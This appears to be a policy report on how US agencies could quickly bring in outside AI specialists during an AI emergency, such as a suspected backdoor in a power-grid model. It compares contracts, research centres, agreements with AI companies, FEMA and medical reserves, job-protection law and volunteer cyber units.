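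An engineer who leaves for a month of government work while her company is in crisis may lose a promotion or her job, and she would not automatically have the legal protection that military reservists have. She has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement, so she may need the company's permission to explain its training methods to the government. The company has good reason to refuse if a competitor's engineer is in the room.

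NSPM-11 leaves these questions open. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, government-contracts lawyer Barbee-Garrett (June 2026) pointed out that the White House had not explained on what terms the reserve would use private staff and companies' proprietary knowledge. Barbee-Garrett also asked whether taking part might become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

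Pressuring companies through their contracts would probably fill a roster of staff to lend, but a company that joined only to protect those contracts could offer the employees it needs least.

### What might persuade companies

Money would do little to make large AI companies more willing to lend staff. Twenty working days of the engineer with a $320,000 salary and $300,000 a year in shares cost her company about $48,000. The government would pay about $12,500 for those days at the 2025 maximum rate for experts. Even full repayment would matter little, because a large company would be more concerned about the work she was not doing. Cost-sharing is much more valuable to a nonprofit with a dozen researchers.

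Access is probably a better incentive. A company that lends staff could get more people with clearances, better contacts in government and earlier warning of attacks on its own models. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary of NSPM-11, the administration offers security partnerships to willing companies. Small Wars Journal reports that cleared specialists already work with the NSA to test and protect commercial models, under an arrangement involving Anthropic engineers.

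The government should still warn every company at risk of an attack, including those that lend no staff. If it gave warnings only to companies in the reserve, as a reward for joining, it would leave other companies' AI systems less safe.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest tax incentives and public recognition for employers. These might help a little, but an agreement made before the crisis would address more of the employer's worries. It could limit how many people the government can call at once and for how long, and specify which company secrets those people may discuss. A company that would refuse to promise its two best engineers might readily promise any two people from a list of ten. The company could also keep the right to hold back staff if its own model had failed.

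That exception would cost the government little, because ethics rules would usually keep those engineers off the official team anyway.

### Whether borrowed staff would protect their own companies

Critics of lending schemes worry about capture, in which an agency starts to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. An engineer lent to the grid investigation might blame the operators for installing the model badly when the fault lay in her company's training data. She might do this without lying, because she trusted her colleagues' work and looked for the fault elsewhere first.

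The opposing argument is that the government cannot understand the newest systems without the people who build them. ARI reads the order for a reserve as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire all the talent it would need in a crisis. O'Brien and colleagues argue that losing access to company experts could make a response noticeably slower and less effective. They also want more research on how the Pentagon's staff exchange with companies handles conflicts of interest.

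Their argument that short technical jobs leave little room for influence is only partly convincing, because section 208 specifically covers investigation and advice.

The agency can resolve much of the disagreement by having different people explain a model and judge it. The developer's engineers can explain their system as company representatives, without becoming federal employees. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Services Australia technical information about the Medicare breach. Government staff and experts with no stake in the company can then decide what went wrong. A second team should repeat the most important tests in case the developer has left something out.

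To protect a company's secrets from staff lent by its competitors, the agency can keep the company's model on isolated computers, record who opens which files and give outside experts only the parts they need. For the most sensitive work, such as examining the model's weights, it could choose people from national laboratories or nonprofits over a competitor's engineers.

Section 207 also offers a precedent for stopping companies from using staff loans to win business. It barred staff whom companies lent to agencies through an older IT exchange programme from helping anyone with a contract at the same agency for a year after the loan ended. Congress could apply that rule to crisis experts. The proposed ban on policy work would address the separate concern that borrowed staff might influence regulation.

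All of these safeguards depend on permanent staff who know enough to question an outside expert's conclusions. A recusal form, for example, will not help much if the only person on the team who understands the model works for its developer.

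## Contracts, research centres and standby agreements

An agency can also use experts without employing them, by contracting with their organisation. An engineer working under such a contract stays on her company's payroll, so the federal pay cap and the ban on outside salaries do not apply to her. She still needs a clearance to see classified information, and the government pays for it, as it does for employees.

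O'Brien and colleagues think contracting could sometimes be faster than hiring, especially if agencies sign the contracts before a crisis. There is some precedent in intelligence work. They cite a government inventory for fiscal year 2007, in which 5% of the intelligence agencies' contractor workforce supported surges in demand.

### Choosing contractors in advance

The main tool is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. It sets the general kind of work and the terms, but not how much the government will buy or when. The government commits only to a minimum purchase. It usually signs with several prime contractors, which deal directly with the agency and can bring in subcontractors, such as a small nonprofit or an independent researcher.

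| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The agency describes the work, invites bids and chooses several prime contractors | Several months or more; choosing a vendor can take up to two years |
| Preparation | The contractors name their specialists, and the agency gets them cleared | About eight months for a first Top Secret clearance |
| Task order | The agency describes a particular job, the contractors compete for it, and one wins | Weeks, or up to two months |
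| Start | The specialists begin work | Perhaps a day or two, if they already have clearances and accounts |

The task-order times are estimates from experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed. A few weeks is fast for federal procurement but much too slow for a suspected attack on the power grid. Procurement law lets an agency skip the competition for a task order when the delay would be unacceptable, but it would be better to issue a task order in advance for the first few days of any AI emergency, so that the agency would only have to call the contractor.

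Competition may be weak in any case, because a handful of companies employ most of the people with the rarest skills. O'Brien and colleagues worry that this could raise prices and leave agencies dependent on one supplier. It could also make the government's capacity look larger than it is if, for example, three prime contractors all plan to call on the same five backdoor specialists.

### Zero-hour retainers and crisis clauses

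Under a "zero-hour" retainer, experts agree to be available but bill the government only for the hours they work. The agency clears them and issues their badges beforehand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) similarly awards advance contracts before a disaster so that it can order goods and services as soon as one strikes.

A retainer that pays nothing between emergencies is cheap, but it gives experts little reason to stay available. A small annual fee might work better. For example, an agency could pay 50 specialists $10,000 a year each to attend two exercises and promise to respond within a day. This would cost $500,000 a year, which is less than the cost of two technical employees at CAISI by the Institute for Progress's estimate. These terms are invented, but they show that the government could afford to pay for a firm commitment.

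To keep the retainer usable, the agency should also include classified information in at least some of the exercises, because contractors' clearances can lapse if they aren't used. Their employer normally needs its own clearance too, which a small AI nonprofit may not have.

A crisis clause in an existing contract's statement of work lets an agency move the contractor's AI specialists to an emergency. The agency is already paying for these specialists, and they may already have clearances and government accounts. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that many contracts, especially in intelligence, let the agency change the focus of the work if its mission demands it. A particular contract may not allow this, so agencies need to check the wording now.

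They also need to check what the contractors' staff can do. In November 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at Alliant 2, a large government-wide technology contract that covers AI and includes IBM among its vendors. It appeared to focus on modernising agencies' computer systems and improving their everyday work. A clause could move the vendors' engineers to the grid investigation within hours, but few might know how to find a hidden trigger in a model.

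### Contracts signed after a crisis begins

An agency with no contract or standby agreement in place can invoke the "unusual and compelling urgency" exception to full and open competition in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. The agency then does not have to publish a notice of the planned purchase, and a rival's protest does not suspend the contract. O'Brien and colleagues caution that other purchasing rules still apply and could slow the response to an AI crisis.

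The city of Atlanta bought emergency help this way, under its own purchasing rules, after ransomware disabled many of its computer systems on 22 March 2018. The attackers demanded about $51,000. The city hired the security company Secureworks for about $650,000 to respond. Within four days, the company said it had finished investigating and containing the attack and was moving on to recovery. The city's procurement records showed about $2.6 million in emergency contracts by 2 April, including roughly $600,000 for advice from Ernst & Young.

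Atlanta's experience shows that contractors can start very quickly, but the city had advantages that an agency facing an AI emergency may lack. Many companies handle ransomware, and their staff did not need federal clearances to work on the city's computers. Recovery was much slower than the first response, and in June more than a third of the city's software programs were still offline or partly disabled. An agency budgeting for an AI emergency should therefore expect to pay for months of repairs after the first team leaves.

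Some agencies could also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The government used them widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to develop vaccines. But they are mainly for research and prototypes, so an agency probably could not use one just to obtain staff. They can also take longer to negotiate than ordinary contracts because few of their terms are standard. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and Homeland Security can sign them, but O'Brien and colleagues report that NIST cannot.

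### Research centres and national laboratories

FFRDCs and the Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the quickest source of outside help. Each has a standing relationship with a sponsoring agency, so the agency can assign work without first finding a company and negotiating a new contract. Many of their staff already have clearances. O'Brien and colleagues call FFRDCs the "path of least resistance" for immediate AI security needs.

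Federal rules also require FFRDCs to be free from organisational conflicts of interest, and let them see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not. This is one reason to prefer them to a competitor's engineers for the most sensitive work.

In the power-grid case, the Energy Department could turn to its own laboratories on the first day. If the crisis struck hospitals instead, the health department would have to arrange the work through the Energy Department and pay for it. The two departments could sign an agreement for this in advance. Congress also limits how much technical staff time the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs each year.

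These organisations have less experience of building the newest AI models. RAND studies how to protect model weights, MITRE tests AI systems for weaknesses, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory develops AI tools for the Pentagon. This work is relevant, but few of their staff are likely to have trained a model as large as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The national laboratories use companies' models, but people can use a model without knowing how the company assembled its training data or why it recently changed the model's safety training.

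A laboratory team would probably do best at running the investigation, testing an isolated copy of the model and protecting the evidence, but it would need the developer's engineers to explain the model. An agency that relied on laboratories alone could easily spend the first week rediscovering what the developer already knew.

### What contractors may not do

Federal law allows only officials to do "inherently governmental" work, which means work that involves using discretion or making value judgements on the government's behalf. Contractors can gather facts, give advice and carry out technical repairs. In the grid case, they could find the backdoor, write the replacement software and recommend that the operators disconnect the model, but an official would have to decide whether to order it.

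That distinction could become meaningless in an emergency. If the only person who understands the model tells an official that it must go offline, the official will probably agree. White House budget office guidance requires agencies to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate a contractor's work and come up with alternatives. It also calls for a process, set up in advance, for reviewing contractors' decisions. An agency with no AI security staff would struggle to meet either requirement.

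Contractors cannot direct federal employees, and officials generally cannot supervise contractors as if they were employees unless Congress has given the agency authority for "personal services" contracts. The agency should instead specify the result it wants, such as a report on the model's triggers by Friday, and let the company's manager assign the work. This is inconvenient in a mixed team, where a federal engineer may want to ask the contractor at the next desk to stop other work and run a new test. A broadly written task order and a company manager in the room would solve most of the problem.

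Conflicts of interest also work differently. The criminal ban on working on matters that affect one's own finances applies to federal employees, and it does not generally cover a contractor's staff. The rules for contractors focus on the company. A contracting officer must look for three problems:

- Impaired objectivity: the company would be judging its own products or those of a competitor.
- Unequal access to information: the company would learn secrets that could help it win later contracts.
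- Biased ground rules: the company would write the requirements for something it hopes to sell.

The officer can exclude the company, limit its role or require safeguards such as separate teams. The agency can also waive the rules if that serves the government's interests. Officials can make these purchasing decisions without treating anyone as a potential criminal, but they would be unwise to pay the developer of the grid's defence system to determine whether its own model was at fault.

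Rules that focus on the company can miss an individual's conflict of interest. An analyst at an independent testing firm might own $200,000 of shares in the developer, even though her firm has no stake in the outcome. The criminal ban would not cover her. An agency can find such conflicts by requiring each specialist to disclose their investments before joining an investigation.

Contractors' records may also be hard for Congress to obtain. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, according to a summary from Barbee-Garrett's law firm. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials judge to be covered by executive privilege. If contractors did most of the work in an AI emergency, the order could make it harder for Congress to find out what went wrong.

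### Agreements with AI companies

The government has several agreements with the companies that build the most advanced models. No public description of these agreements includes a duty for the companies to supply people in an emergency.

CAISI's testing agreements are the most developed. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five agreements are voluntary. NIST says they cover testing before and after a model's release, joint research and information-sharing. Companies often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

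This would save time in a crisis because CAISI's staff might already have tested the model and would know whom to call at the company. But the company could respond by sending a document or a lawyer instead of technical staff.

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether they signed any by then. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, attacking models together to find weaknesses, helping companies vet their staff and protecting data centres. In most of these activities, the government helps the companies. The list does not include companies lending engineers to the government, although joint exercises could show officials which engineers they would want.

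Other arrangements made in 2026 have the same gap:

- Early access to models under the June executive order is voluntary. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was discussing it with developers, but did not say whether any had given it an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.
- A coordination group announced in July brings AI developers together with essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. They share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.
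- Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers monitoring, outside audits and repairs. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

The Super Intelligence Force's October demand for cooperation comes closest to an obligation. But it covers only incidents that a company's own systems cause, so it would not require Google to send engineers to investigate someone else's model.

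The government might be able to compel some help under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that Congress must periodically renew. The act's priority power lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of other work, but it excludes contracts of employment. An agency could perhaps require a company to start a contracted investigation immediately, but it could not force a particular engineer to work for the government. O'Brien and colleagues say the act's usefulness for an AI surge needs more research.

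The administration's treatment of Anthropic complicates any standby agreement. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for testing and threat intelligence. An agency that wanted Anthropic's engineers on call might need such an exception and should get it in advance.

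Adding an emergency clause to CAISI's agreements would be a modest first step. Each company could promise a contact who answers at any hour and two engineers who know the affected model and can join a call within, say, 12 hours. They would represent the company, so the government could often start working with them without appointing them or reviewing their shareholdings. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a promise to lend staff for a month, since they would want to explain their own model anyway.

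## How existing emergency reserves recruit and mobilise people

An agreement for specialists to respond within hours only helps if they come. The government already runs reserves for hurricanes, epidemics and cyberattacks, and auditors have examined some of them closely. The fullest records come from FEMA, which has called up thousands of people at a time.

| Reserve | Who the members are | Pay | Civilian job protected? | Planned notice | What happened |
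|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA reservists | On-call temporary federal employees | Only when deployed | Yes, since 2022 | 24 hours | About one in twelve ignored a call-up in 2017 |
| Surge Capacity Force | Federal employees who volunteer | Usual salary | They keep their federal job | 48 hours | 239 people from outside Homeland Security deployed in the first 13 days in 2017 |
| National Disaster Medical System | Doctors, nurses and others, as intermittent federal employees | When deployed | Yes | Varies | About 1,200 deployed for COVID-19 by late March 2020 |
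| National Guard cyber units | Part-time members of the military | For training and duty | Usually | Varies | Helped several states after cyberattacks |
| Detachment 201 | Part-time Army Reserve officers | Military pay | Yes | Not designed for emergencies | Advised the Army on technology |

### FEMA's reservists

FEMA reservists serve two-year appointments and must be ready to deploy on 24 hours' notice, according to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020). A reservist who turns down three deployments in a calendar year without a good reason, such as a family emergency, can lose the appointment.

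When managers at a disaster ask for staff, a computer system searches for available people with the right job title and level of qualification. It generally starts with those who have waited longest since their last deployment. If someone declines, the request goes to the next person. By then a full-time response team has usually arrived and set up an office, so reservists join an operation that is already running.

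Reservists made up about 32% of FEMA's deployed workforce at the peak of the 2017 disaster season and 44% at the peak in 2018. FEMA depended on them, but many disaster staff who had listed themselves as available declined to deploy when asked. In those two years, the refusal rate ranged from 18% for the California wildfires of December 2017 to 48% for Hurricane Maria. These rates cover all types of FEMA disaster staff, so the rate for reservists alone may have been higher or lower.

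Officials told GAO that harsh conditions in Puerto Rico and exhaustion after two earlier hurricanes explained much of the refusal rate for Maria. They also said reservists found it hard to leave their other jobs, which the law did not protect at the time.

Reuters reported in 2018 that about 500 reservists, one in twelve, had ignored FEMA's request to deploy during the previous year's disasters. When reservists don't reply, an agency loses time waiting before it asks someone else. FEMA now treats 24 hours of silence as a refusal, but an AI reserve would need a much shorter limit for an emergency such as a suspected attack on the power grid.

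A reserve can also run out of people because its members are already deployed. On 1 November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% of FEMA's main disaster workforce was available to deploy, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. Only 9 of the 2,585 people who help survivors apply for aid were available, and 13 of the 1,637 in logistics. An AI reserve with ten specialists in hidden backdoors could have almost none left to deploy on the first day of a crisis.

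FEMA has struggled to recruit enough reservists. It had 6,793 at the end of fiscal year 2017, 15% below its target. Officials traced part of the shortage to 2012, when FEMA required reservists to serve more days and gave many experienced people less senior positions. Many reservists left. An AI reserve could lose people the same way if it recruited them for two weeks a year and later asked for two months.

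The permanent organisation around the reservists has recently shrunk. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. GAO found that FEMA had made its cuts without first working out how many staff it needed. Arab News' *Trump’s new DHS head reverses course, reinstating FEMA workers* reported that in 2026 the agency still had about 7,000 reservists and planned to renew eligible ones for two years.

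### People who were qualified only on paper

FEMA's system for certifying staff is a warning for anyone planning to keep a list of AI specialists. Each person has a task book listing the training and practical tasks for a particular job. A more experienced colleague watches the person work and signs off each task. Managers then review the completed book, and a board also reviews candidates for more senior jobs.

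The procedure often failed to identify who could do the job. GAO held 14 focus groups with disaster staff who used the system, and in every one, participants described colleagues who had qualified but could not do their jobs well. Managers at one field office said 20 staff listed as qualified could not do basic tasks, such as accessing their own programme's computer system. In ten of the groups, participants also knew capable people whom the system listed as unqualified.

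Part of the problem was that people had reasons to sign off tasks too easily. Reservists received a pay rise when they qualified, and managers had targets for the share of staff who did. One supervisor admitted signing off tasks for a woman he thought could not do them well. FEMA later sent her to a small disaster as the only person responsible for her area, and she could not do the work.

The focus groups were not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common such cases were. But the incentives would be similar in an AI reserve whose officials wanted to announce that they had recruited 500 experts. It would be safer to have someone outside the reserve's management test its members.

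FEMA generally recorded one main job title for each person, which could hide experience in other fields. Logistics managers complained that a single title covered most warehouse staff, so they had to ask new arrivals what they could do and sometimes assign work by trial and error. The title "AI engineer" would be at least as vague. A reserve should record the specific tasks each person has done, such as finding a planted backdoor in a large language model, and when they last did them.

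### Civil servants on loan from other agencies

The Surge Capacity Force lets FEMA borrow employees from other federal agencies for up to 45 days. Congress authorised it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Volunteers need no disaster experience, and their own agencies continue to pay them. FEMA reimburses the agencies for overtime and travel, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020).

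After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deployed more than 1,100 of its employees from outside FEMA through its Surge Capacity Force. In 2017, after three hurricanes and the California wildfires, it opened the force to the rest of the federal government for the first time. That year, 4,063 volunteers served, including 1,323 from 34 agencies outside DHS.

The expansion produced impressive numbers but was disorderly. FEMA was ready to use Homeland Security staff because it kept a list of volunteers and updated it every quarter. It had no such list for other agencies and no firm promise that they would take part, and many of their officials had never heard of the force. FEMA had to find a contact at each agency, wait for volunteers' names and run background checks. It waived the usual training to save time.

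The plan was to deploy people within 48 hours. Thirteen days after the force opened to all agencies, 239 volunteers from outside Homeland Security had deployed (Giaritelli, 2017, *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions*). According to another government figure at the time, 906 volunteers were registered and ready. These volunteers already worked for the government, so people outside government would probably take even longer to deploy.

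Volunteers already on a reserve's list may still need their manager's permission to deploy. The Department of Commerce's *DHS Surge Capacity Force* (2025), a brochure for its employees, lists confirming a supervisor's approval as the first step in deploying. This is sensible in normal times, but it lets a busy manager keep a volunteer from deploying when FEMA needs them.

The force has shrunk quickly. FEMA activated about 1,290 volunteers for Helene and Milton in 2024. GAO found that FEMA expected to have 600 available for the 2025 hurricane season and about 240 for 2026. The agencies that lend people have been cutting their own staff. A plan to borrow model evaluators from CAISI or network defenders from CISA could face the same problem.

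It is also hard to tell how much the volunteers helped. DHS OIG criticised FEMA for measuring success only by whether it supplied the number of people its teams had requested. FEMA had no formal way to collect feedback on the volunteers' work. An AI reserve could easily record when each person accepted, when they got access to the system and whether their findings proved correct. Without those records, Congress would have trouble judging whether the reserve was worth its cost.

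### Doctors who are needed in two places

The National Disaster Medical System (NDMS) is closer to what an AI reserve would need, because most of its members are skilled professionals who work outside government. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) appoints them as intermittent federal employees and deploys them in teams. Most provide medical care, and others identify the dead or treat search dogs and other working animals.

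The responders covered in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) have the same liability protection as full-time federal employees while deployed, according to officials quoted in the report. AI specialists would want this too. An engineer who disconnects a faulty model from the power grid could cause a blackout, and few people would volunteer if a utility could sue them for an honest mistake.

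In December 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Disaster Medical System (NDMS) had 3,667 members, 58% of its target of 6,290. By 27 March 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had deployed about 1,200 of them, some to help passengers leave infected cruise ships. That was about a third of the roster, but HHS may not have asked everyone, so turnout among those asked may have been higher.

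GAO thought the target itself was unreliable because HHS had not considered whether it would be enough for a nationwide emergency or several emergencies at once. After a hurricane, local nurses may already be treating victims at their own hospitals, but HHS can bring in nurses from other states. During a pandemic, hospitals in those states may need their nurses too.

The law on NDMS requires HHS to set rules for people who have signed up with more than one emergency service, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*. AI planners should set similar rules, because contractors, National Guard units and a federal reserve could all be counting on the same few specialists.

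Training has been uneven. HHS requires online courses before deployment and offers optional in-person training, which officials consider more useful but too expensive to provide often. GAO pointed out that HHS could not tell whether its online course on protective equipment worked until people had deployed. A practical test before deployment would solve that problem fairly cheaply. An AI security reserve could give reservists a model with a known fault and see whether they find it.

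Keeping a roster current takes work even when nobody deploys. The Medical Reserve Corps is a separate network of volunteers, and GAO recommended that HHS make its local units update their numbers and activities regularly. By September 2025, the corps' regional staff were reporting weekly on how many units had recorded any activity. A small AI reserve could check its list by telephone every few months.

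### The right to return to a civilian job

The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA) gives military reservists a legal right to return to their civilian jobs after service. Employers must give them the seniority, status and pay they would have had if they had never left, and must not discriminate against people because they serve.

FEMA reservists had no job protection under USERRA until September 2022, when Congress extended the law to them through the *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2022), or CREW Act. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2021) had argued that the lack of protection made it hard to recruit and keep people with other full-time jobs, especially as FEMA paid reservists only when they deployed.

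FEMA's *Employment and Reemployment Protections for Reservists* (2024) explains that a reservist must tell her employer she is leaving but does not need its permission. The employer cannot make her use her holiday, and it cannot refuse to take her back because the deployment came at a bad time. If she serves for 30 days or fewer, she normally returns for her next shift after travelling home and resting for eight hours. After serving 31 to 180 days, she has 14 days to apply to return.

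The protection covers permanent, temporary and part-time employees, including executives, at employers of any size, but not independent contractors. It ends if a person's total service while working for one employer exceeds five years, although a reservist who served a few weeks a year would never reach that limit.

The burden on an AI company could be considerable, because it could not stop its best engineer from leaving to serve during a crisis. But the law does not make the company keep paying her salary. Under FEMA's guidance, her service counts towards her pension, but the guidance does not mention company shares. An engineer with $300,000 a year in unvested shares would want to know how serving would affect them before she joined a reserve.

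In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the extension to cost the government little, less than $500,000 over five years, and to produce about five more complaints a year. The law's effect on recruitment is less clear. FEMA had about 7,000 reservists in 2026, only slightly more than in 2017, but a hiring freeze from January 2025 to May 2026 may have hidden any benefit. The trend is harder to judge because CBO put the number at 12,400 in 2021, which may have included other on-call staff.

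Members of a new AI reserve would not get this protection automatically. The CREW Act covers people whom FEMA appoints to respond to disasters and emergencies that the president declares under the Stafford Act, or to train for that work. The theft of an AI model might never lead to such a declaration.

USERRA also covers any other group that the president designates "in time of war or national emergency", so a president could perhaps protect AI reservists during a declared emergency without a new law. But people deciding whether to join need to know beforehand that they will be protected, and training between emergencies might not qualify. A short law like the CREW Act would reassure them much more.

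Job protection also cannot make an employer value the service. A company could give a returning engineer her old title and salary while a colleague takes over the project she cared about most. She might win a discrimination case over a lost promotion, but many people would rather not sue their employer.

### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*.

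The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) says the unit's members work part-time as senior advisers on particular projects. The Executive Brief's *Cloudflare, Facebook AI Research, and Sutter Hill execs join Det 201* reports that they can work remotely and must serve at least 112 hours, presumably each year. That is only 14 eight-hour days, which a busy executive could probably spare. It is enough time to advise a general but not to become familiar with a complicated military AI system.

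The Army recruited the executives before it had settled what they would do. Later that month, Defense One's *Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) reported that little of their work had been defined. In July the executives were still in training and had no assignments, according to Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025).

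Their ties to companies that sell to the Pentagon caused more concern. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not stay out of business dealings with the Defense Department. A year later, an Army spokesman said members had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also had to disclose their finances confidentially, and lawyers reviewed each task, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

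Both accounts could be accurate. An officer can avoid his company's business while in uniform and still sell its products to the Pentagon in his civilian job. But that separation does not fully answer the critics, because he could learn about the Army's plans on duty and then return to the company. Because disclosures are confidential, outsiders also have little chance to check whether the rules work.

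The restrictions also keep the Army from using some of the expertise it recruits. Sankar is one of the best-known executives in military AI, but Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role. Miller added that Sankar had been very helpful with managing the Army's talent.

By June 2026 the Army was satisfied enough to add three more members: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. It had also shortened its process for commissioning skilled civilians by about a year, which suggests that some delays in bringing in outsiders are easier to remove than they look.

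The Army credits the first four executives with helping find ways to speed up munitions production, adapt self-driving technology for military robots and send software developers to combat units. It has given few details, so outsiders cannot judge how much they contributed. Detachment 201 shows that senior technologists will accept part-time public service, but the unit has not faced an emergency, so it is unclear whether they would leave their regular work within a day.

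Military rank might help in a crisis. Miller argued that units respond differently to someone in uniform, and the officers can be deployed like other soldiers. That would be useful if a military AI system failed on a base overseas. Rank seems much less useful at CISA or a power company, where a commission would add military training without giving the engineer any more authority over the grid.

### National Guard and volunteer cyber units

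The National Guard has a few thousand people in cyber units. They train part-time, and often have civilian jobs in technology or security. Many have security clearances. A governor can call them up for state duty, and the president can bring them under federal command. The Army Reserve has its own cyber protection brigade, which answers only to the federal government.

Governors have used National Guard cyber teams several times. Colorado brought them in after ransomware hit its transportation department in 2018, and Louisiana did so after cyberattacks on schools in 2019. In July 2025, Minnesota's governor activated the Guard to help St Paul four days after the city detected a cyberattack. These teams are more dependable than volunteers because their members must obey orders to deploy. But most of their experience is in restoring networks, and they would need extra training to investigate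 a faulty AI model.

USERRA, the federal law that protects service members' civilian jobs, covers a Guard member's state duty only if it lasts at least 14 days or responds to a nationally declared emergency or major disaster. So a member who spends a week repairing a city's computers may have to rely on state law to protect her job.

Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps, an unpaid volunteer force started in 2013, has had around 100 members. At first it could deploy only if the governor declared a state of emergency. For years no cyberattack met that threshold, so the volunteers trained but were not deployed. A 2017 law let the state use them for smaller incidents, including at local governments and schools. It also required background checks and agreements on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and protected volunteers from many lawsuits.

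Ohio created its Cyber Reserve in 2019 under the head of its National Guard. Its civilian members volunteer for training and receive pay when the governor calls them to duty. In June 2024 the reserve helped Cleveland after a ransomware attack closed City Hall to the public. This model may suit people who would never join the military but want to work with a team that has commanders, equipment and a clear legal role.

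Estonia has a larger tradition of voluntary defence. After cyberattacks disrupted its banks, media and government websites in 2007, technology specialists began to organise, and in 2011 their group became a formal unit of the Estonian Defence League, the country's volunteer defence force. The unit, called the Cyber Defence League, probably has a few hundred members, including people from banks, telecoms companies and government. It can help civilian authorities in peacetime, but its public record consists mostly of training, exercises and advice. It is therefore a good model for building trust between companies and the state, but weaker evidence of how many members would turn up in a major crisis.

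Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, so its specialists are much more likely to know each other than American ones are. A federal AI reserve could easily copy Estonia's exercises, but it would be harder to get an engineer in San Francisco to trust an official in Washington she has never met.

### The executive reserve of the Cold War

President Eisenhower established the National Defense Executive Reserve in 1956, using powers from the Defense Production Act. Federal agencies recruited business executives and other experts and trained them for government posts they would take in a war. A railway manager, for example, might have helped decide which freight could move first.

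Members kept their ordinary jobs and attended occasional training. The reserve was meant for mobilising the whole economy. That never happened, so agencies had little reason to keep paying for training that nobody used, and over time they let their units shrink or disappear. Congress had also worried since the early 1950s about business executives working for the government while their companies paid them, a concern that critics later raised about Detachment 201.

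The legal basis for the executive reserve survived the Cold War. Under an order President Obama signed in 2012, an agency can still set up a unit. To activate it, the agency needs a written finding from the homeland security secretary that an emergency affecting national defence exists and makes the unit necessary. In principle, an agency could recruit AI specialists this way while the underlying act remains in force. But an accidental failure in a hospital's AI system might not count as a defence emergency, in which case the agency could not activate the unit.

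Michigan and the executive reserve both set the threshold for mobilising people too high for the emergencies that occurred. Michigan lowered its threshold and gave its volunteers more chances to work. An AI reserve could avoid the problem by allowing small deployments from the start, such as a weekend spent examining a suspicious model at CAISI's request.

### What would be different for AI

Medical reserves can rely on licences. A doctor from Ohio has passed standard examinations, and officials can check her licence in minutes. She may need practice working without a hospital, but what she knows about treating a broken leg will still be useful in five years.

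No equivalent licence exists for finding a backdoor in an AI model, and AI skills go out of date much faster. FEMA's trouble certifying its staff suggests that a new qualification could easily become a formality. AI reservists would probably need a practical test on a recent model every six to twelve months, set by people who do not benefit when reservists pass.

FEMA can bring in reservists from Oregon after a hurricane in Florida because the storm leaves most reservists' homes and employers untouched. Geographic spread would help less in an AI crisis, which could tie up staff at every large AI company at once. The pandemic is a better comparison than a storm, and HHS had not planned for enough medical staff to respond to a nationwide event.

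A reserve of 100 people could lose 30 because they work for companies caught up in the crisis. If the other 70 refused at the 43% rate FEMA saw for Hurricane Irma, about 40 would come. Spread evenly across O'Brien and colleagues' eight kinds of specialist, that is five of each, which might be enough for the first days at one power company but not for an emergency lasting weeks in several places.

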